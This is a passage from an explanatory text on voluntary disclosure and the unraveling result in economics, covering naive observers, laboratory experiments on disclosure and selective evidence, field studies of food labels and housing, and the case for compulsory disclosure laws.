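The condition is stricter than necessary under the show-or-hide rule, because managers outside a pool can break it up by joining it. Suppose buyers in the running example never pay more than 0.9 for a firm. If they paid 0.9 for firms whose managers stayed silent, managers of firms worth more than 0.9 would lose nothing by staying silent together. But managers of less valuable firms would then stay silent too, and the price of silent firms would fall. So every manager discloses with probability one, even though those in the top tenth would gain nothing by disclosing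 if they were the only ones silent.

Under the richer rule, the same managers can say "at least 0.9" and keep everyone else out of their pool. The condition is then close to necessary. If no member of a pool gains by separating, its members can state exactly which outcomes belong to it while everyone else proves their own outcome. This is an equilibrium whenever the observer can deter other statements by assuming the worst.

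As with disclosure costs, players' preferences before they learn the outcome don't affect the equilibrium. In the running example, risk-averse managers would all rather receive 0.5 for certain than the uncertain price that disclosure brings, but full disclosure is still the only equilibrium.

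## What experiments and markets show

Full disclosure requires observers to treat silence as bad news and players to expect this. Laboratory experiments can test both conditions, because the experimenter knows which outcomes players hide and can compare them with observers' guesses. Players usually disclose good outcomes but often hide middling or poor ones, even where the theory predicts disclosure.

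### Observers who take silence too lightly

Suppose that buyers in the running example only partly allow for the manager's motives. They give weight n to 0.5, the average value of all firms, as if silence told them nothing. They give the remaining weight, 1 − n, to the true average value of silent firms. If managers of firms worth less than t stay silent, buyers pay

s = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2

for a silent firm. A manager at the threshold is indifferent, so t = s, which gives

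t = n/(1 + n).

Suppose firm values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a share n of investors naively value any silent firm at the overall average of 1/2. The other investors correctly infer what silence means, and a firm's price is the average of all investors' valuations. If n is 20%, managers of firms worth less than 1/6 stay silent. Managers hide some outcomes whenever n is positive. The averaging proof of full disclosure doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the observer's belief about silence is correct.

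Missing evidence or a cost of disclosure could hide exactly the same outcomes. The table shows how much of either it would take.

| Weight on the prior average (n) | Outcomes hidden | Price of a silent firm | True average of silent firms | Share of managers without evidence that would hide as much | Disclosure cost that would hide as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25% | 0.02 |
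| 10% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 4% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 25% | 0.17 |

To identify naive buyers, we need to know both which firms disclose and how the price of silent firms compares with their true value. When evidence is missing or costly, buyers value silent firms correctly on average, but naive buyers in this example pay twice what those firms are worth.

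Managers may also be the ones who reason badly. A manager who follows only two rounds of the unraveling argument will disclose a value above 0.25 and hide anything lower. If every manager does this and buyers understand it, silent firms sell for 0.125, and managers of firms worth between 0.125 and 0.25 lose money by staying silent. If buyers are naive, every silent manager gains from silence. An experiment can separate the two explanations by checking whether some managers lose money by staying silent.

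We can also read n as the share of observers who are completely naive, provided that each player meets one observer at random. Naivety reduces disclosure more if buyers bid against each other. Two completely naive bidders would be enough to raise every silent firm's price to 0.5, and half of all outcomes would then stay hidden.

### What observers guess after silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game and asked players and observers about their beliefs. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected observers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Observers acted on their stated beliefs, but many weren't skeptical enough about players who disclosed nothing.

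This is what we would expect with naive observers. The players understood that observers would not penalize them for hiding poor outcomes, so they hid them.

However, the study found this lack of skepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback". Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, review the experiment and note that feedback helped participants reach the equilibrium.

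An older experiment is more favorable to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, studied blind bidding, a film-business practice in which cinemas bid for films they haven't seen. In their laboratory markets, a seller could reveal an item's quality for free or let buyers bid blind. An equilibrium in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behavior well. The markets didn't start at this equilibrium but unraveled toward it, and by the end the items tended to go to the right buyers.

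Benndorf and colleagues describe the same experiment more cautiously, saying that participants learned to reveal information over 16 to 22 rounds but that revelation remained incomplete. The two descriptions are compatible, since a theory can predict the direction and end point of a process that hasn't finished.

It is a little surprising that skepticism did so well in an auction, where the most optimistic bidders set the price. This may be because bidders who think too highly of an unseen item learn from their mistake when they win it and find out what it was worth.

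Competition between sellers doesn't seem to replace this kind of learning. In theory, competition can lead sellers to reveal the truth even when buyers are unsophisticated. But Penczynski and Zhang (2018) ran an experiment comparing competing sellers with a monopolist, and Benndorf and colleagues report that its buyers weren't skeptical enough in either case and were even less skeptical when sellers competed.

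Learning about silence also gets harder as disclosure improves. In the running example, a buyer with n = 50% encounters a silent firm one time in three. When n falls to 5%, only about one firm in twenty-one is silent, so the buyer rarely sees evidence of the remaining mistake. Someone who buys a house once a decade will get very few lessons of either kind.

### How far people follow the argument

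Li and Schipper tested their sales game, with qualities from 1 to 4, on 372 participants at the University of California, Davis, who played 30 rounds each. Partners and roles changed at random each round, so everyone played both roles. Each participant was paid for one randomly chosen round and received $17.48 on average, including a $5 show-up fee.

Half the participants played with four possible qualities throughout. The others played an easier version for the first 15 rounds, in which quality could only be 2 or 3, and then switched to four.

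A round counted as unraveling only if the true quality was the lowest in the seller's message and the buyer bought exactly that many units.

| Group | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualities throughout | 68% | 84% |
| Two qualities, then four | 73% | 69% |

Random choices would have produced unraveling 12% of the time with four quality levels and 19% with two. People's choices produced it far more often, and those who played the same game throughout improved by 16 percentage points.

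Feedback may explain much of the improvement. Participants saw only their own payoffs after each round, but each row of the buyer's payoff table had four different numbers, so a buyer could work out the true quality by looking up the payoff. The seller's payoff was proportional to units sold, so sellers learned how buyers had responded to a vague message.

The second group also learned from its first 15 rounds, but couldn't apply the lesson when four qualities were introduced in round 16, even though the game's logic was the same. Over 15 rounds with four qualities, its success rate was 69%, hardly better than the 68% of complete beginners. These participants seem to have learned which message to send or how to respond to it, but not why. Experience with restaurants that withhold information may therefore not teach people how to judge pension funds that do the same.

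The number of steps in the argument mattered less than one would expect. The theory requires the seller to reason through two levels when there are two possible qualities and six when there are four. Yet success rates in the first 15 rounds differed by only five points, no more than random choices would produce.

Other details do fit the theory. The share of sellers who chose the predicted message rose with their quality, from 35% to 88%, and the choice also requires the least reasoning when quality is high. The 35% figure is less of a problem for the theory than it looks, because a seller of quality 1 can't mislead a skeptical buyer. Any true statement by that seller leaves quality 1 possible, and a buyer who assumes the worst will buy one unit. Buyers made the predicted purchase between 59% and 99% of the time, less often as messages became vaguer.

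It is hard to tell how deeply people reasoned, because a single good choice may be luck. In the first round with four qualities, about half of the sellers and 57% of the buyers made choices that fit the highest relevant level. When Li and Schipper required a participant to be consistent in at least 26 of 30 rounds, only 15% of sellers qualified, compared with 62% of buyers. Participants who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning also reached higher levels, but the effect was small. Ten more correct answers out of 30 went with an increase of about half a level.

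Benndorf and colleagues used a computer in place of an employer, so workers could not profit from an employer's naivety. The workers were in groups of six, with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Each could pay to reveal their productivity or conceal it for free. Workers who revealed theirs earned that amount minus the cost, and the others earned the true average productivity of everyone who concealed.

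In the only equilibrium, everyone but the least productive worker reveals. The experiment had 44 groups across four versions, and revealing cost either 100 or 28. In the simultaneous versions, workers had to guess what the others would do. In the other versions, they watched each other's current choices on a screen for five minutes and could change their own as often as they liked.

| Version | Share of the five best workers who revealed | Groups that reached the equilibrium |
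|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, cost 100 | 55% | 0% |
| Simultaneous, cost 28 | 78% | 30% |
| Choices visible, cost 100 | 67% | 42% |
| Choices visible, cost 28 | 95% | 73% |

In the hardest version, the revelation rates of the six workers, from most to least productive, were 73%, 91%, 64%, 45%, 0% and 0%. The worker with productivity 448 should reveal, but only if the four above do so first, and none of the 11 people in this role took the risk of revealing.

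To explain this pattern, Benndorf and colleagues use *level-k reasoning*, in which people at level 1 respond to people who don't think strategically (level 0), people at level 2 respond to those at level 1, and so on. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, 82% of people reached at least level 1, 45% at least level 3 and only 7% level 5. If people at level 0 always conceal, then in the hardest version the best worker needs level 1 to reveal, the next best needs level 2, and so on up to level 5. These shares predict an average revelation rate of 46%, somewhat below the observed 55%.

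The workers in this game could also have concealed because revealing gained them little. When revealing costs 100 points, each of the five workers gains only about 24 points after that cost, provided all better workers have revealed. The best worker, for example, gets 507 instead of 483. When revealing costs 28 points, the gain is 96. The lower cost therefore makes the reasoning easier but also quadruples the points lost by mistakenly concealing, so we can't credit the whole improvement to easier reasoning.

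In the versions with visible choices, disclosure can stall at the higher cost if the best worker conceals. The second-best worker then gets 482 by revealing and 483 by concealing, so they have no reason to reveal first. The best worker concealed in a quarter of these groups. At the lower cost, the second-best and third-best workers would each gain by revealing even if everyone else concealed, so one worker who conceals can't stop the others from revealing.

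A related process may take place in some markets. Benndorf and colleagues cite comments that Akerlof made to a German newspaper about car insurance with a device that tracks how people drive. He suggested that careful drivers would install the device first, which would make insurance without it more expensive, until people who refused it might not get insurance at all. In this story, drivers only need to look at the current premium and don't have to foresee how the process ends.

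Players also differ in what they want observers to believe. In *Communication with evidence in the lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) represented each game as a graph showing which types would gain from being mistaken for which others. Types whose interests matched the observer's disclosed fully, and other types sent vague messages. Observers did better when the graph had no cycles, and players did better when it had one. This fits the theory of worst-case types, since a cycle leaves a skeptical observer with no obvious type to assume. But Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that the data mostly fit a non-equilibrium model in which people only rule out obviously bad strategies.

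### Why a short list favors full disclosure

Experimenters usually give players a short list of possible outcomes. With a short list, a little naivety may have no effect on disclosure.

Suppose the firm has five equally likely values from 0 to 4, and buyers' naivety is n = 20%. If only the manager of the worthless firm stays silent, buyers pay 0.4 for a silent firm. The manager of a firm worth 1 still gains 0.6 by disclosing, so all managers of firms worth 1 or more disclose, as the theory predicts. If values were continuous, the same naivety would lead managers to hide a sixth of outcomes.

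The gap between the worst value and the next one supports disclosure here, because a manager with the second-lowest value gains from hiding it only if buyers are naive enough to pay more than that for a silent firm. With five values, this can't happen in any equilibrium if n is below one third, but with Grossman's box of up to 100 apples, it can happen once n is slightly above 1%.

A longer list of possible values would therefore be a better test. With five equally likely values, players stay silent at most 20% of the time if observers are fully skeptical, and exactly 20% of the time if n is 20%. With 101 values, they stay silent at most 1% of the time in the first case and about 17% in the second. Finding 20% silence with five values would be very weak evidence about which case to expect when outcomes are continuous.

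Li and Schipper's experiment takes a small step in this direction by comparing two qualities with four, but both numbers are small. Even if buyers had inferred nothing from complete silence and thought all four qualities equally likely, their best purchase according to the payoff table would have been two units. Sellers of qualities 3 and 4 would still have gained by proving their quality.

Having only a few possible outcomes also makes learning easier. The worst of five outcomes occurs one time in five, so observers repeatedly see what silence means. When outcomes are continuous and disclosure is nearly full, they would hardly ever see it. Both effects suggest that laboratory success rates are too optimistic a guide to the continuous game, although limited reasoning could still have an effect in either direction. Players who watch a market price, as in Akerlof's example, don't need a longer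 chain of reasoning when there are more outcomes.

### Choosing which evidence to show

In most of these experiments, the player can prove the exact outcome. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a version of Milgrom's sales game in which the player can have more evidence than the observer can take in. The player knows the true state and has N signals about it, but the observer can see at most K of them. The experiment had six versions, with K equal to 1 or 3 and N equal to K, 10 or 50. Observers always knew both numbers, so their mistakes can't be explained by not knowing how much evidence the player had.

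Suppose the state is good or bad with equal probability, and a player receives N signals but can show only one. Each signal is favorable with probability 80% in the good state and 20% in the bad one. With N = 1, a favorable signal means that the state is good with probability 80%. With N = 10, a player in the bad state has at least one favorable signal 89% of the time, so showing one raises the probability of the good state to only 53%. With N = 50, almost every player has a favorable signal in either state, so showing one is almost no evidence that the state is good.

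Players in the experiment understood this well. They often concealed unfavorable evidence when N equaled K, as in earlier studies, but when N was larger they rarely concealed anything and showed their best signals instead. As N rose, observers became more skeptical of the same evidence, which the theory also predicts.

But observers weren't skeptical enough, and their guesses were too high in all six versions. They handled unselected evidence fairly well but made larger, similar-sized mistakes about silence and selected evidence. Selected evidence caused more error overall because it was much more common than silence. Farina and colleagues show that adding a simple form of naivety to their model accounts for all these mistakes.

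A minority of players showed their best evidence when the state was good but withheld it when the state was bad, even though showing it would have helped them. No standard disclosure model allows for this behavior. Farina and colleagues call these players *deception averse*. They could show only genuine signals, but they avoided using them to create a false impression. As a result, players in this experiment revealed more than the theory predicts, whereas in most disclosure experiments players reveal less.

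### Food labels, rankings and house prices

Evidence from markets points the same way as the laboratory, but its causes are harder to identify. Benndorf and colleagues summarize four field studies.

Mathios (2000) studied food before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat products had a label, while less healthy ones often didn't. The healthiest products disclosed, as the unraveling argument predicts, but disclosure didn't spread to all the rest. This could be because some shoppers were naive, or because shoppers disagreed about which products were better. Some people buy a fatty product because they like the taste, so its maker may gain little by proving that it has slightly less fat than the fattiest ones.

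Bederson and colleagues found in 2018 that restaurants that could choose whether to post their hygiene results did so more often when the results were better. In the basic model, every restaurant above the worst grade should disclose, so disclosure shouldn't rise gradually with the result. A gradual rise suggests that restaurants differ in some way customers can't see, such as how much they lose by posting a grade or how many of their customers would notice a missing one.

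Luca and Smith (2013) found that business schools publicize only the rankings in which they did well. This is closer to the experiment by Farina and colleagues than to simple silence, because a school can choose among several rankings. It also differs from the basic game because anyone can look up a published ranking, so the school controls only what readers notice. Farina and colleagues cite a similar finding by Koehler and Mercer (2009), that mutual fund companies promote their better-performing funds.

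The housing market offers the most useful comparison because its disclosure rules changed. Frondel, Gerster and Vance (2020) studied owners' asking prices when energy ratings became compulsory in advertisements. Owners lowered their prices only once they had to disclose, and those who had previously not disclosed their ratings lowered them more.

If buyers had been valuing houses with no disclosed rating correctly on average, compulsory disclosure should have raised the prices of some and lowered those of others, with little effect on the average. In the running example with n = 20%, by contrast, it would lower the average price of the silent firms from 0.17 to 0.08. The fall in asking prices is therefore evidence that buyers had been overvaluing houses with no disclosed rating. It isn't conclusive, because asking prices reflect owners' hopes as well as what buyers will pay. Some owners may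 also have learned how inefficient their house was only when the law made them get a rating.

In each of these markets, several premises could fail at once, as with the estimate from managers' earnings forecasts.

### Whether to make disclosure compulsory

US regulations require some restaurants to display hygiene grades and calorie counts, listed companies to publish accounts, and house sellers to reveal certain defects. Grossman thought such rules add little to a ban on lying when disclosure is cheap, because skeptical buyers already give sellers a reason to volunteer the facts.

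He extended the argument to qualities a seller can't prove. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Risk-averse buyers value full coverage at more than it costs to provide, so a seller with a reliable car loses by offering less. Buyers who see a partial warranty should conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them.

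Both parts of the argument assume that buyers have rational expectations. Experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Farina and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption. If n is 20% in the running example and disclosure is free, buyers overpay for silent firms by 0.08 on average. A law that forced every manager to disclose would end the overpayment.

Whether the law is worth having depends on the cost of disclosure, c. Without it, and with the same naive buyers, managers of firms worth less than (0.2 + 2c)/1.2 stay silent. Requiring them to disclose saves buyers more than it costs the managers only if c is below about 0.07. Even then, the saving is a transfer from sellers to buyers, since the firm is worth the same to whoever owns it.

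The case for a law is stronger when a false impression leads people to buy the wrong thing. In Li and Schipper's experiment, a buyer who took two units of the lowest quality rather than one earned $8 instead of $14. The seller gained $4 from the mistake, so together they lost $2. A shopper loses in the same way by buying a food they would not have chosen after reading the label.

An alternative is for policymakers to help customers "to understand the sound of silence", as a column on VoxEU argues they should. In the running example, halving n from 20% to 10% would reduce the share of hidden outcomes from 17% to 9% without forcing anyone to disclose. But general education may not help much, judging by the participants who failed to apply a lesson from two qualities to four. A notice saying "this restaurant has a hygiene grade and has chosen not to show it" would require less of people, because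 it would point out the silence when they need to interpret it.

Compulsory disclosure also does little about selection. A rule requiring sellers to show three facts has no effect on a seller who already shows the best three out of fifty. Farina and colleagues found almost no concealment in such cases, so a mandate would have had almost nothing to correct. Regulators could try to ban selection, but it is much harder to detect than silence. Farina and colleagues discuss several indirect remedies and warn that each could backfire.

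They also find that a mandate can have mixed effects even when the player has no more evidence than the observer can see, because of the deception-averse minority. In the example with one signal, suppose a player shows a favorable signal only when the state is good and otherwise says nothing. An observer who knows this and guesses the more likely state is right 90% of the time. If a law forces the player to show every signal, the observer is right only 80% of the time, because the player can no longer hold back a misleading favorable signal.

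Theorists also raised doubts soon after Grossman's paper. Farrell's (1985) *Voluntary Disclosure* examined how robust and how important the unraveling result is. The result can matter for policy if, for example, it affects what sellers choose to find out, which Grossman's model takes as given.

Suppose that managers in the running example don't know what their firms are worth but can pay for a test, and that buyers can't see whether a manager has taken it. If the law requires managers to disclose any result, buyers know that a silent manager hasn't taken the test, so they pay 0.5. A manager who takes the test also gets 0.5 on average, minus the cost of the test, so nobody takes it.

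If disclosure is voluntary, a manager can take the test, show a good result and hide a bad one. When buyers pay s for a silent firm, this option is worth (1 − s)²/2, which is at least 0.125 because s is never above 0.5. Every manager therefore takes the test if it costs less than 0.125. Buyers then know that every manager has a result, so they pay nothing for a silent firm, and managers disclose all their results. In this case, buyers would learn nothing if the law required disclosure.

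Buyers don't necessarily benefit from those tests. If the information only changes the price, testing is a waste, and managers would be better off if nobody did it. A test that reveals a dangerous product, however, may be worth far more than it costs. A law could avoid the problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure, as hygiene inspection rules do, but the regulator would then have to know in advance which tests are worth their cost.
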